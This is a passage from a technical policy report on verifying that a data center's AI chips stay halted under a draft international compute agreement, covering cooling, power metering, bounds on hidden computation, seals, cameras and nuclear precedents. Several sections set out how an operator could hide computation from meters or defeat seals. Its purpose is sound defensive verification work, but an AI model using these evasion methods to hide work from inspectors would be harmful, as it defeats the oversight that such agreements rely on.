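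Very short runs need no cooling system because the building and equipment absorb the heat, but they accomplish little. If the whole example site ran at full load for five minutes, it would perform about 3 × 10²² operations, three percent of the draft agreement's limit. An operator could save the results, let the servers cool and continue later, but the heat from each run would have to leave the building before the next one.

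An operator could also replace the cooling that the verifier removed. Replacing 100 MW of cooling would be a large construction project that inspectors would probably notice, while replacing 1 MW might take one delivery. Removing the cooling can therefore greatly delay the restart of a whole site, but it does much less to delay the small restart that one team of electricians could do in an hour.

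### Cooling systems run on software too

Firmware usually controls when chips throttle or shut down automatically, and the operator controls the firmware, so a verifier cannot treat either response as an independent safeguard. A log showing that every chip shut down from overheating is no more trustworthy than any other log. However, firmware cannot change how much heat a chip produces for the power it draws. If an operator raised the temperature limit, the chips might run longer, but they would be more likely to fail.

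Software also runs the pumps and valves. In the rack that Alkharabsheh and colleagues tested, a motorized valve designed to open if it failed controlled the building's cold water. *Cooling Performance Testing of Attaway's Negative Pressure CDU* (Smith, Martinez and Irwin, 2020) describes a supercomputer with three coolant distribution units and valves that automatically switch racks to another unit if one stops. These designs protect the owner from a cooling failure, but they also mean that the servers may still have coolant when a control screen shows a stopped pump or a closed valve.

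Attaway, a 650 kW machine at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, also has fans that speed up if the liquid cooling fails. Smith and colleagues ran it at full load with the liquid cooling off. The fans kept it working for a short time before it began to throttle. Staff turned the liquid cooling back on after eight minutes.

A verifier who wants to disable the cooling should therefore ask for a physical change, such as a drained loop, a missing section of pipe or a steel plate bolted across it. Inspectors can see these changes without using the operator's control system. The verifier would also need the air handlers and server fans disabled.

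Electricians should disconnect the power before anyone removes the cooling. Data Center Dynamics' *ASHRAE publishes liquid cooling guidelines as chip power moves into uncharted territory* reports that ASHRAE's two main concerns about a loss of cooling are throttling and hardware damage. Vertiv warns that memory and power regulators may lack the protection that chips have. During Hurricane Sandy in 2012, the data center operator Zayo had generator trouble in New York and shut down part of its cooling to save power, and the site soon began to overheat, according to ACHR News' *The Heat Is On But the CRACs Are Off Now What* (2013). A state that wanted to keep its chips for later use would have good reason to refuse a halt that worked by overheating them.

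### Measuring heat in the coolant

Inspectors can calculate how much heat the water is removing with the same equation used to size a cooling system. They need a flow meter on a coolant pipe and a thermometer at each end of the loop. If the verifier owns these sensors, the result doesn't depend on the operator's software.

Inspectors need to measure the cooling water's flow as well as its temperature, because steady, cool water could mean either that the servers are off or that a large flow is carrying their heat away. Electronic Design's *The Hidden Signals Inside a Liquid-Cooling System* similarly warns that a rack's temperatures can stay almost unchanged while its cooling loop has problems.

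Even then, a large flow of water makes small amounts of heat hard to detect. If the example site's pumps still move 2,400 kg a second, 1 MW of heat warms the water by only 0.1°C. In tests by Alkharabsheh and colleagues, the thermometers on the building's water loop were accurate to about 0.4°C at 20°C. If two such thermometers were off by that much in opposite directions, the heat measurement would be wrong by about 8 MW, the heat from 8,000 chips. Reducing the flow to 24 kg a second would cut the possible error to about 80 kW, the heat from ten servers. So if the pumps have to keep running during a halt, the verifier should ask for a low flow and use more accurate thermometers.

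Sensors on the coolant also don't measure heat that leaves by air. In the server that Alkharabsheh and colleagues measured, the liquid carried about 75 percent of the processor's heat in normal operation. A second loop or an open vent could remove more heat without those sensors detecting it. Warm coolant doesn't prove that AI chips are running either, because other computers, transformers and pumps also produce heat.

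Inspectors could check for running servers by switching off a room's cooling for an hour and recording the temperature. One of the rooms that Lin and colleagues modeled measures 30 by 24 meters, is 4 meters high and holds about 100 racks. A single 8 kW server would warm the air there by about 8 degrees in an hour if nothing else absorbed the heat. In practice, the racks would warm up too, and the rise would be closer to 1 degree, which a change in the weather could also cause. A full rack of four servers would produce a clearer rise of about 4 degrees. The test is cheap, but it works only if inspectors know that the room has no other way to lose heat.

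### What a thermal camera can see

A thermal camera measures infrared radiation and turns it into a picture of surface temperatures. An inspector could use one from the aisle to scan racks much faster than electricians could test them for voltage. A running air-cooled server should stand out because it blows warm air from its back.

The inspector has to wait before scanning, because a server stays warm after it loses power. The estimates in *Job Class Thermal Intent Aware Liquid Cooling Allocation for AI Data Centers* imply a time constant of 0.08 × 12,000 = 960 seconds, so the temperature difference between the server and the room falls by about 63 percent every 16 minutes. A server that was 35 degrees warmer than the room would be less than 1 degree warmer after an hour. If a rack were still warm the next morning, the inspector should find out why.

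A cold thermal image is weaker evidence that a server is off than a warm one is that it's on. The camera measures only surface temperature, so a steel door can hide a warm server, and shiny metal can reflect the temperature of something else. Liquid cooling can also carry heat away before it reaches the outside of the case. Even when a server looks warm, the image doesn't show what it is doing or whether it is idle. Thermal images are therefore best for choosing which racks to test, and a voltage test should determine whether those racks have power.

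From outside the site, an infrared camera can capture the roof and the cooling equipment but not the chips. That should be enough to show whether something is giving off tens of megawatts, if the heat leaves through equipment in view. Smaller or more spread-out sources are harder to detect. In the telescope's cooling system, the coolant was no more than about 3 degrees warmer than the outdoor air, so its dry cooler would barely stand out in an infrared image. An image taken outside the example site might support a claim that the whole site has stopped, but it could easily miss 1,000 chips still running.

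### The cooling tower at Yongbyon

North Korea once destroyed a cooling tower to show that it was giving up a nuclear reactor. The reactor, at Yongbyon, produced plutonium for weapons and gave off roughly 25 MW of heat, a quarter as much as the example site. North Korea shut it down in July 2007 under an agreement with the United States, China, Russia, Japan and South Korea. IAEA inspectors confirmed the shutdown on site and monitored it. Over the following months, North Korean workers began to disable the reactor, partly by cutting pipes in its cooling system and removing the inside of the tower.

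On June 27, 2008, a day after handing over a declaration of its nuclear activities, North Korea blew up what remained of the cooling tower in front of foreign television crews. The demolition was a dramatic sign of commitment, but it added little evidence that the reactor was off, because inspectors had already confirmed the shutdown and the tower no longer worked.

The agreement collapsed within a year. North Korea expelled the inspectors in April 2009, and in April 2013 it announced that it would restart the reactor. Analysts studying satellite images concluded that it had connected the reactor to a newer reactor's pump house on the nearby river instead of rebuilding the tower. Removing 25 MW of heat takes about 600 kg of river water a second if the water warms by 10°C. From late August 2013, less than five months after the announcement, the IAEA saw in satellite images that steam and cooling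 water were leaving the site. It considered these signs consistent with a running reactor but could not confirm this without access.

The IAEA went on using cooling water, which carries away the reactor's heat, as evidence long after the tower had gone and the inspectors had left. It saw no signs that the reactor was running from December 2018 until July 2021. The discharge of cooling water was then among the signs that the reactor had restarted.

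For data centers, the case shows that destroying one piece of cooling equipment does not remove every way to cool a site. It is weaker evidence of how long replacement would take, because the five years between the demolition and the restart mostly reflect North Korea's political decisions, and its engineers could use an existing pump house.

Data centers also differ from reactors in ways that make small violations harder to detect. The Yongbyon reactor produced its heat in one core that nobody could move, so analysts knew where to look. A data center operator can run just one percent of its chips or move some to another building. A thousand chips would give off only 4 percent of the reactor's heat.

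## Reading the meters: telling chips that are off from chips that are idle

A thousand running chips give off about 1 MW of heat, which thermometers in a large flow of cooling water can miss. They also draw about 1 MW of electricity, which a meter on their supply cables measures directly. But a low reading could come from idle chips or from chips doing a small amount of hidden work. To tell these apart, the verifier has to know what the meter would read if the operator were honest. That reading is zero for de-energized chips, but it varies for idle chips, and chips doing hidden work can stay within the idle range.

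### Why one reading fits many workloads

Kimpson and colleagues model the power that a chip draws as:

power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

In symbols, *P* = *rF* + *P*₀. The overhead, *P*₀, is the power that does not go into calculations, such as power lost to current leaking through the transistors.

Suppose a meter shows a chip drawing 300 W, of which 100 W is overhead. The other 200 W, or 200 joules a second, goes into calculations. With that same 300 W reading, the chip could be doing 100 trillion operations a second if each takes 2 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), or 400 trillion if each takes 0.5.

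The energy per operation varies because a chip uses energy mainly when its circuits switch between 0 and 1:

*r* = *α* × (*C*/*N*) × *V*²

Here *α* is the share of the circuits that switch in each clock cycle, *C* is their total capacitance, *N* is the number of operations per cycle and *V* is the supply voltage. The operator influences all of these. Multiplying zeros switches few circuits, so *α* is low. Numbers with fewer bits need less circuitry and let the chip do more operations per cycle. A 10 percent cut in voltage reduces the energy per operation by 19 percent. Clock speed does not appear in the formula because a faster clock raises the power and the number of operations per second in the same proportion. It raises the energy per operation only if the voltage has to rise too.

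The operator's choice of fan, clock and sleep settings also affects the overhead. Random meter errors average out over a month, but the effects of these settings do not, so measuring for longer does not reduce the share of computation the operator could hide.

### The most computation a reading can hide

Kimpson and colleagues calculate the largest amount of hidden work that a power reading cannot exclude. They assume that nobody has tampered with the meter and that the operator really did the work it declared, which the verifier has to confirm in some other way. The energy used over a period is then:

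*E* = *r*_d*C*_d + *r*_h*C*_h + *E*₀

*C*_d and *C*_h are the numbers of declared and hidden operations, *r*_d and *r*_h are their average energies per operation, and *E*₀ is the overhead energy.

The verifier knows only *E* and *C*_d. It has grounds for suspicion only if *E* is more than an honest operator could have used, which is the declared work at its highest energy per operation plus the highest normal overhead. A cheating operator can stay below that level by doing the declared work as cheaply as possible, keeping the overhead low and spending the difference on hidden work. This gives an energy limit:

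*C*_h ≤ [(*r*_d,max − *r*_d,min) × *C*_d + (*E*₀,max − *E*₀,min)] ÷ *r*_h,min

To compare chips and periods, the researchers divide by the number of operations the chip could do in the same period at its peak rate, *F*_max, in the number format of the declared work. If the declared work uses a share *u* of that capacity, the energy limit becomes:

*u* × (*r*_d,max − *r*_d,min)/*r*_h,min + Δ*P*₀/(*r*_h,min × *F*_max)

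Δ*P*₀ is the difference between the highest and lowest overhead power, or the width of the overhead band.

Hidden work also needs time on the chip. The declared work takes up at least a share *u* of the period, which leaves at most 1 − *u* for hidden work. If the chip runs the hidden work's number format *γ* times as fast as the declared format, the capacity limit is (1 − *u*) × *γ*.

The bound on hidden work is the smaller of two limits, one from energy and one from time. More declared work makes extra energy use easier to explain but leaves less time for hidden work, so the bound is highest when a chip is partly busy. The bound is measured in units of one machine's full capacity, and it can exceed 1 because hidden work in a faster format can include more operations than the chip could do in the declared format.

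### Measurements on an A100

The team measured these quantities on NVIDIA's A100, the H100's predecessor. The A100's published peak is 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and twice that on 8-bit integers.

| Quantity | Value on the A100 |
|---|---|
| Energy per declared 16-bit operation | 1.10–2.19 pJ |
| Lowest energy per hidden 8-bit operation | 0.51 pJ |
| Lowest energy per hidden 16-bit operation | 0.76 pJ |
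| Overhead power | 59.8–101.0 W |

Without a check on the number format, the declared range would be far wider, from 0.786 to 19.5 pJ. The format alone changed the energy per operation by a factor of 13.5, compared with 1.88 for the values of the numbers and 1.04 for whether they were stored in nearby or distant memory.

To measure how much energy a hidden operation adds, the researchers ran a fixed amount of declared work in each 10-second period, added more and more hidden multiplications, and recorded how much the total energy rose. This method excludes the overhead energy that the chip would have used anyway.

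The overhead was measured in five states, including a cold chip with no program loaded and a chip that had just finished a heavy calculation. The 25 readings ranged from 62.9 to 96.2 W, a spread of 33.3 W. Allowing for a meter error of 5 percent in each direction widens the spread to 41.2 W.

In the worst case, the declared work uses 42 percent of the chip's capacity. The energy limit is then 0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10)/0.51 + 41.2/(0.51 × 312), or 0.90 + 0.26 = 1.16. The capacity limit is 0.58 × 2, also 1.16. A meter therefore cannot rule out that the chip did more hidden work than the declared work it could have done at full capacity over the whole period.

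This bound assumes that the declared work, the overhead and the hidden work can all use the least possible energy at the same time, which may be impossible. To test how much an operator could actually hide, the researchers compared two runs with the same declared operations. The honest run used numbers that take a lot of energy to multiply. The cheating run used numbers that take little, and spent the saved energy on hidden 8-bit work. It passed the energy test while hiding 0.41 of a machine, at a level of declared work where the bound is 0.72. The true worst case for this chip therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16, and even the lower figure is large.

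### What would lower the bound

A verifier can do better with more information than a meter reading. Kimpson and colleagues add several conditions one at a time, keeping the earlier ones in place.

| Condition added | Worst case, in machines |
|---|---|
| The verifier has a meter and has checked the number format | 1.16 |
| The verifier reruns the declared work on its own hardware | 0.34 |
| Hidden work takes at least as much energy as measured parts of a language model | 0.071 |
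| The chip has a program loaded throughout the period | 0.059 |

A verifier can rerun the declared work to find how much energy it should have taken, but only if the verifier knows the clock speed, and with it the voltage, at which the operator ran the chip. No one can yet check the clock speed without trusting the operator, and until someone can, the researchers expect the bound to stay near 1. They also assume that the verifier's hardware and the operator's differ by only 0.05 pJ per operation, a figure based on A100s of the same type.

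The largest proportional drop, from 0.34 to 0.071, comes from assuming that the operator's hidden work is useful. The 0.51 pJ figure is for multiplying zeros, which accomplishes nothing, so the researchers also measured transformer blocks, the repeated units of a language model, using a trained model and real text. The more efficient of two configurations used at least 2.53 pJ per operation, about five times the figure for zeros. Useful hidden work probably takes more energy than multiplying zeros, but the researchers do not claim that 2.53 pJ is a minimum for all useful work.

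The 0.059 figure therefore applies to one favorable set of conditions. If the operator hides 16-bit work, which the researchers think is more likely for frontier training, the worst case with only a meter and a format check is 0.66.

### When the operator declares no work

If an operator claims that its chips are idle, *u* is zero. The uncertainty about declared work disappears, and the capacity limit of 2 is too high to matter. Only the overhead term remains:

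Δ*P*₀/(*r*_h,min × *F*_max) = 41.2 W ÷ (0.51 pJ × 312 trillion per second) ≈ 0.26

This is much better than 1.16, but it still leaves room for a quarter of the chip's capacity. With the transformer blocks' 2.53 pJ, the result is about 0.05. The table shows the same calculation for several overhead bands from the same paper.

| What the verifier knows about the overhead | Width of band | Hidden share at 0.51 pJ | Hidden share at 2.53 pJ |
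|---|---|---|---|
| It could be any of the five measured states | 41.2 W | 0.26 | 0.052 |
| The chip has a program loaded throughout | 31.3 W | 0.20 | 0.040 |
| It lies between the median readings of the five states | 23.9 W | 0.15 | 0.030 |
| A trusted sensor reports it directly, with a 5 percent error | 8.5 W | 0.05 | 0.011 |

These shares are upper limits. Kimpson and colleagues demonstrated hidden work alongside declared work, but not on a chip that was supposed to be idle. Power also stays at the top of their overhead band only briefly. After the heavy calculation, readings fell from 96.2 to 76.5 W over five consecutive measurements. A chip that has done nothing for a week should not draw 96 W, so a verifier could reasonably question that reading. The bottom of the band is the reading for a cold chip with no program loaded, and hidden work requires one.

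If the same shares applied to the example site, 0.26 would equal 26,000 chips, which could reach the draft agreement's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 11 hours. A share of 0.052 would take a little over two days, and 0.011 about 11 days. So even with a good meter and a favorable assumption about the hidden work, a verifier still could not certify a month of idleness under the draft agreement. The verifier would be in a better position if the halt targeted only frontier training with hundreds of thousands of chips, because 0.052 of this site is about 5,200 chips.

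The site figures show only the rough scale of the problem. The measurements come from one GPU model (the A100), one NVIDIA driver version and one computing cluster, and the H100 may behave differently. The researchers could not control the clock, so they estimated the effect of voltage rather than measuring it. They measured energy with the A100's built-in counter, but a verifier's meter on the power feed would also include power-supply losses and electricity for cooling, which would widen the overhead band.

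There is also no published bound for a whole site. An operator can choose how to divide declared and hidden work among many chips, and Kimpson and colleagues leave open how to account for that. Multiplying a single-chip result by 100,000 assumes every chip is at the same extreme, which is unlikely at an honest site, but a cheating operator could try to arrange it.

### What an idle chip draws

Measurements on other chips show why it is hard to check a claim that a chip is idle. Vadari (2026), in *The Model Parking Tax*, found that an H100 drew 71.8 W with no program loaded and 121.7 W when a program had opened a session on the chip but was doing nothing. The session raised the chip's clock speed from 345 to 1,980 MHz and kept it there.

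Filling up to 64 GB of the H100's memory changed its power draw by less than 1 W, and the chip drew the same power holding a real language model as it did holding empty data. A meter might therefore show that a program has a session open, but not whether a large model is loaded and ready to use.

This state can last a long time. Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, recorded data every second for 31 days from 756 GPUs at a university. They distinguish "deep idle", in which no program is loaded, from "execution-idle", in which a program is loaded but shows almost no activity. All six types of GPU they studied, including the newer B200, drew more power in execution-idle than in deep idle. One L40S, a smaller data center GPU, drew about 110 W in execution-idle and 35 W in deep idle. In a separate test, a GPU's power and clock speed were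 still raised after about 34 minutes without work. The researchers suspect that chips keep their clock speeds high to respond quickly when work arrives.

An operator could therefore honestly call a chip idle at either 72 or 122 W. Across the example site, the difference is 5 MW, enough to run about 5,000 chips. The verifier should specify which state counts as idle, preferably the one with no program loaded. At the default settings Vadari used, a chip that had loaded a program for hidden work would then draw about 50 W above the idle level before it calculated anything.

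The extra 50 W is useful against a careless operator but less reliable against a determined one. Lei and colleagues built a program that saves energy by lowering the clock during inactive periods, and an operator could use the same method to shrink the difference. Vadari notes that nobody has studied how limits on a chip's power affect this difference. It also varies between chips. In the same study, one A100 drew 80 W with a session open and another drew 105 W. A verifier might have to measure each chip's idle power before the halt, while it could still watch what the chip was doing.

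"Idle" also needs a stricter definition in a halt than in energy research. Lei and colleagues count a chip as execution-idle if its compute and memory activity stay below 5 percent and its data traffic stays below 1 GB a second. That is sensible for finding wasted electricity, but an operator could keep 100,000 chips within these limits and still do a lot of computing.

### From one chip to a server

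A verifier is more likely to meter servers or racks than single chips, so it also has to allow for the power drawn by the server's other components. *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (Latif, Newkirk and colleagues, 2024) measured the power draw of a server with eight H100s at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States.

| State of the server | Median power |
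|---|---|
| Idle | 1.86 kW |
| Training an image classifier, small batches | 4.68 kW |
| Training an image classifier, large batches | 6.26 kW |
| Training a language model | 7.92 kW |
| Stress test of GPUs and ordinary processors | 8.43 kW |

The language-model run supports the example site's figure of about 1 kW per chip. The two image-classifier runs differed only in batch size, the number of pictures the server processed at a time. The small-batch run drew less power but took five times as long and used four times as much energy. Someone who checked the power at only one moment would therefore judge the run that used more energy to be less serious.

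The idle server drew nearly a quarter of the power it used when training the language model, and most of that idle power went to parts other than the GPUs. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) reports 72.5 W for an idle H100, close to Vadari's figure. Eight of them would draw 580 W, leaving nearly 1.3 kW for the fans, memory, ordinary processors and other components. An operator can reduce some of these loads, for example by slowing the fans, and use the saved power for hidden work.

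If all 12,500 servers at the example site were idle, they would draw about 23 MW. A 5 percent uncertainty in that figure would be 1.2 MW, enough to run more than 1,000 chips. An operator could also hide computing within the idle draw, for instance by switching off 1,000 idle servers and using the 1.9 MW saved to bring about 300 others from idle to full load, without changing the total.

With the sensors built into the chips, a verifier would not have to allow for other equipment, but these sensors report through the operator's software. *Part-time Power Measurements* (2023) also found that NVIDIA's sensors had errors of roughly 5 percent, rather than the 5 W the company had claimed. On an A100, each reading covers only 25 milliseconds. Kimpson and colleagues cite a finding that a new reading appears about every 100 milliseconds, which would leave three-quarters of the time unmeasured. This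 hardly matters for a steady idle load, but the sensors could miss short bursts of work. A verifier should therefore use a meter that adds up energy continuously, as an ordinary electricity meter does.

### Why zero is easier to check

A de-energized chip draws no power, so it has no overhead band. The numerator in the formula for hidden work then contains only the meter's error, and the verifier does not need to know the energy per operation, the clock speed or the number format.

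The power that chips draw at idle makes it hard to check that they are doing no work, but it makes it easier to check that they are off. Kimpson and colleagues never measured less than 62.9 W on their idle A100, or about 60 W after allowing for meter error. Vadari measured 53.7 W on another version of the A100. A chip that uses 5 W for secret computing must also draw at least ten times that just to be on. An ordinary server draws much more, and the one that Latif and colleagues tested used 1.86 kW before doing any work. A meter that reliably detects 500 W on a circuit that should be dead would therefore detect a single idle server. If the servers were supposed to be idle, an extra 500 W might come from a change in fan speed.

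Each of the 200 distribution units at the example site can carry about 1 MW, so a meter accurate to 0.5 percent of that maximum could be wrong by 5 kW, more than the power drawn by two idle servers. If all 200 meters were wrong by that much, they could miss a total of 1 MW. Since the expected reading is zero, the verifier can instead use more sensitive instruments or check for voltage on the server side of the gap. Checking for voltage is simpler, because voltage is present at nearly its full level even when the current is small, and because a current meter might not detect a generator connected beyond the distribution unit.

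A broken meter reads zero, and so does a current sensor clamped around the wrong cable. Inspectors can check a current sensor by passing a small known current through a wire looped around it. If the meters are installed before the halt, inspectors can also check them by watching the readings fall from full load as the operator shuts down each hall.

### The residual load

A site that has halted its AI chips still uses electricity for lighting, fire alarms, cameras, pumps and perhaps some ordinary computers. A verifier who has only a meter on the main supply can mistake power drawn by hidden chips for part of this load.

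Suppose the residual load at the example site is normally between 1.5 and 2.5 MW, depending on the weather and the time of day. An operator could keep the real load at 1.5 MW and use another 1 MW to run chips. The meter would read 2.5 MW, still within the normal range. This is the overhead problem again, for a building instead of a chip. One megawatt can run about 1,000 chips at full load, which would reach the draft agreement's limit in about 12 days. The operator might get more out of the same power by running the chips at a lower voltage, so 1,000 is not a strict maximum.

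If the site's load falls from its full 100 MW to a residual 2.5 MW, an observer would be right to conclude that almost all the chips have stopped. That could be enough to show that nobody is using the site for frontier training, but not to certify that all 100,000 chips are off.

A list of the residual equipment helps if the verifier can check it. Inspectors could switch off each item for a few minutes and check that the total power falls by the expected amount. The operator would need to explain any power left over. Inspectors could also ask the operator to switch off the entire residual load briefly, apart from safety equipment. But this tests only that moment, and an operator could stop the hidden chips just before it. Metering each residual circuit separately is better, because an extra 50 kW is obvious on a lighting circuit that normally draws 20 kW.

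The verifier can also limit the residual load physically. If lighting, alarms and cameras draw their power through a transformer and fuses that cannot carry more than 50 kW for long, the operator could run at most about 50 chips from that supply, even with everything else turned off. Fifty chips would need almost eight months to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. The verifier would not need to know what the equipment normally draws, but inspectors would have to check that nobody had replaced the fuses. Large pumps and ordinary computers would need separate supplies with their own meters.

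### Where to put the meters

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes a trade-off in choosing what to measure. A few standard electricity meters may be enough for a whole data center, but the verifier then has to estimate and subtract the power used by other processors, network equipment and cooling, and each estimate adds error. Measuring AI chips individually avoids most of this, but it may require a new server design with a sensor between each chip and its power supply. Scher and Thiergart point out a further difficulty at sites that mix AI chips with other chips, or newer chips with older ones that use more energy for the same work.

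At the example site, the options would look like this:

| Meter location | Number of locations | Reading if chips are idle | Reading if chips are de-energized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main supplies, including on-site generators | a few | about 25 MW in total | residual load, about 2 MW |
| Outputs of the distribution units | 200 | about 23 MW in total | zero |
| Rack inputs (two for each of 3,125 racks) | 6,250 | about 7.4 kW per rack, adding both inputs | zero |
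| Individual chips | 100,000 | about 72 or 122 W each | zero |

More detailed metering helps a lot with idle chips, because less power drawn by other equipment has to be subtracted. With de-energized chips, most of the benefit comes from moving the meters from the main supply to the 200 outputs of the distribution units. Readings there should already be zero, so metering the 6,250 rack inputs or 100,000 chips adds much less. Electricians also removed a link or a section of busbar at each of the distribution outputs, so one inspection can cover both the gap and the meter.

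This works only if equipment that has to stay on, such as a network switch or storage server in the same row, does not share those outputs. Otherwise, the expected reading is no longer zero, and the verifier has to decide how much power is normal. The operator should therefore move such equipment to another circuit before the halt begins.

Meters at the distribution units would still miss a cable that bypasses them, so the verifier can compare their readings with those from the main supplies. If the 200 outputs read zero and the metered residual circuits draw 2 MW, but the site draws 3 MW, then 1 MW is going somewhere else, and inspectors should trace the cables until they find it. This comparison could miss a bypass small enough to fall within the error of the main meters, and it would miss one powered by a generator that inspectors haven't found and metered. For those cases, the verifier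 has to rely on voltage tests at a random sample of servers.

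## Keeping a site shut between inspections

A voltage test shows only that a server had no power during the test. At the example site, one team of electricians could have 1,000 chips running an hour after the inspectors left and disconnect them again before the next visit. To certify that the site stayed shut for a whole month, the verifier needs continuity of knowledge, which is unbroken evidence that nothing has changed since the last inspection. Nuclear inspectors cannot stand beside every container of plutonium, so they use seals, cameras and sensors, which would also work in a data center.

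### Seals and tags

The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) divides these tools into containment and surveillance. Containment means the parts of a building, container or machine that keep people from reaching or moving an item undetected. Surveillance means observation by inspectors or recording devices. At the example site, electricians have removed a link from the output of each of the 200 distribution units. The steel cabinet around each gap could serve as containment, and a camera facing the cabinets would provide surveillance.

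A seal joins the cabinet's door to its frame so that nobody can open the door without breaking the seal or the cabinet. Its purpose is to show that somebody has been inside, so it does not have to resist force as a lock does. Inspectors have to examine the seal, the wire or cable that attaches it, and the cabinet itself, because somebody could unscrew the back panel and leave the seal on the door intact.

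Passive seals have no electronics, and inspectors use each one only once. An identification number and unique markings make a passive seal hard to replace with a copy. Inspectors check some types on the spot and take others back to the IAEA's headquarters in Vienna. A broken passive seal shows that somebody opened the cabinet after the last visit, but not when. Active seals have a battery-powered circuit that continuously monitors a loop, often a fiber-optic cable, and records every opening and closing. Some can also report remotely, so the verifier could learn of an opening within minutes.

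A tag identifies an object but does not close it. If inspectors tagged circuit boards that the operator had removed from its servers, they could later confirm that the same boards were still in storage. The IAEA also places seals between a heavy container and something immovable, so that inspectors don't have to lift the container to examine its underside. A verifier could seal crates of boards to a building's frame in the same way.

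Roger Johnston's team at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States tested more than 200 kinds of seals and reported that a trained person could defeat nearly all of them quickly with simple tools. The team argued that inspectors would catch much more tampering if they learned what it looks like on each kind of seal.

If inspectors notice tampering with a seal nine times out of ten, an operator who opens one cabinet to restart 1,000 chips has a 10 percent chance of escaping notice. If a camera also catches nine openings out of ten, and the seal and camera fail independently, the chance falls to 1 percent. Restarting the whole site means opening at least 100 cabinets, which inspectors would almost certainly notice if the seals failed independently of one another. But an operator who had found a way to open one seal without a trace could open the others the same way. The IAEA normally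 applies two measures where checking the nuclear material again would be difficult, and a verifier could likewise combine devices that fail for different reasons.

### Cameras and sensors

Unlike a seal, a camera can show who entered a room and what they carried. It doesn't have to film continuously. If refitting a link takes an hour, a camera that takes a picture every ten minutes should capture about six pictures of the work. But it could easily miss somebody closing a switch, which takes seconds, so the verifier has another reason to insist on removed parts instead of open switches.

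With one camera for each distribution unit, the example site would produce 28,800 pictures a day. Nobody could study them all closely, so the verifier would rely on software to pick out changes, as the IAEA does. Camera surveillance fails if the lights go out, something blocks the view or the software doesn't flag the important picture. Cameras also can't show whether a cable carries current.

Sensors can measure that directly. The IAEA's term for a sensor that works without an inspector present is "unattended monitoring system." One such system calculates a research reactor's power from the temperature and flow of its coolant, using the same equation as the heat measurements at a data center. In a Brazilian Journal of Radiation Sciences article, Whitlock describes monitors for a Canadian type of reactor that operators refuel while it is running. Inspectors cannot reach the fuel until it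 arrives in the storage pool, so the monitors count it as it leaves the reactor. The designers began making room for these monitors in the standard plant in the late 1970s.

At the example site, the verifier could put a voltage sensor and a current meter on the server side of each gap. These sensors would detect a restart almost immediately, even if the seals had failed. A camera might catch somebody laying a cable to bypass them.

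### Inspectors who stay

Resident inspectors live near a site and work there every day. They can investigate an alarm within minutes, follow an unfamiliar cable and notice changes that no sensor measures. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees safety at American nuclear weapons sites, has resident inspectors at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. According to the board's *Savannah River Site Resident Inspectors Activity Report* (2026), they noticed in April 2026 that some lockout instructions at a chemical plant no longer explained how to check that equipment was safely de-energized. Workers only had to write their initials and the date to confirm that somebody had done the check. The inspectors objected that without written steps, the right groups of staff could not review the method beforehand.

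A similar decline could happen during a long halt. After six months of finding every circuit dead, inspectors might begin to sign for tests they had not done carefully. They might also grow friendly with the operator's staff or come under pressure from the host government. Rotating the inspectors and requiring them to record where and how they made each test would help.

Continuous presence requires someone to be awake on site at all hours. A week has 168 hours, so one post takes just over four people working 40 hours each, or about five once holidays and illness are included. Keeping two inspectors on duty would therefore take a team of about ten.

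### Shut reactors under the 1997 agreement

The United States and Russia used seals to keep each other's plutonium production reactors shut. These reactors make plutonium for nuclear weapons. The two governments first signed a shutdown agreement in June 1994, but Russia did not let it take effect because its last three running reactors also supplied heat and electricity to Siberian cities. According to Bellona (2001), a 1995 study concluded that the best solution was to convert those three so that they stopped making weapon-grade plutonium. Vice President Al Gore and Prime Minister Viktor Chernomyrdin signed a new agreement on September 23, 1997, and it took effect the same day.

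A White House fact sheet, reprinted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *Gore-Chernomyrdin Commission* (1997), describes the main rules of a US-Russian agreement on production reactors. The United States had shut all 14 of its production reactors by 1989, and Russia had shut 10 of its 13. Under the agreement, neither country could restart any of these 24. American and Russian monitors would install seals or other equipment on the reactors and check them periodically, so that nobody could restart one undetected. The fact sheet does not give the interval between checks. A joint commission would oversee the agreement and settle disputes.

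The agreement had separate rules for material still being produced. American monitors would check tags and seals on containers of new Russian plutonium, and measure randomly chosen containers to confirm their contents. Once Russia had converted its three running reactors, the monitors would also measure random samples of fresh fuel and place devices where spent fuel came out.

Each country admitted the other's monitors to sites that had been among its most secret. The State Department's *U.S.-Russia Plutonium Agreement Plaque* records a 1998 monitoring visit to Hanford, in Washington State, where the last reactor had stopped in 1987. The Department of Energy gave members of the delegation a disabled control panel from the reactor as a souvenir. According to NNSA's *Plutonium Production Reactor Agreement*, the agency in charge of the nuclear weapons stockpile carried out the monitoring for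 the United States with the Defense Threat Reduction Agency.

Neither country is known to have restarted a shut reactor. Russia was supposed to convert its three running reactors by the end of 2000, but the two governments later decided to close them instead, and the United States helped to build fossil-fuel plants to replace their heat and power. That also took longer than expected. GAO, the American government's audit office, recommended more realistic dates for a 2003 shutdown agreement, and by April 2008 the two governments had exchanged diplomatic notes to revise its terms. Russia stopped making weapon-grade plutonium in 2010, ten years after the original deadline.

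This record shows that two rivals can accept each other's seals and inspectors for years. It provides much less evidence about whether the seals would have caught a determined cheater, because neither side had much reason to cheat. NTI's *Russia's Policies and Approach to Plutonium Management, Use and Disposition* (2024) estimates that Russia had accumulated about 128 tonnes of weapon-grade plutonium by 2010. American officials thought that the three running reactors could together make 1.5 tonnes a year. Secretly running one reactor of that size for a year would have added about 0.4 percent to Russia's stock.

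The monitors could leave long gaps between checks because a violation would have taken years to matter, but at the example site, a prohibited training run might take hours or days.

### How long the gap between checks can be

Wasil and colleagues argue that verification should detect a violation before the country gains any meaningful advantage from it. For a halted site, this gives a timing condition:

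longest unobserved interval + time to detect + time to respond < restart time + time to complete the forbidden work

The left side assumes the worst case, in which the operator starts reconnecting chips just after a check. The time to detect includes confirming that something is wrong, for example by examining a seal in a laboratory. The time to respond ends when somebody has stopped the chips again or the other government has taken the action it needs to protect itself.

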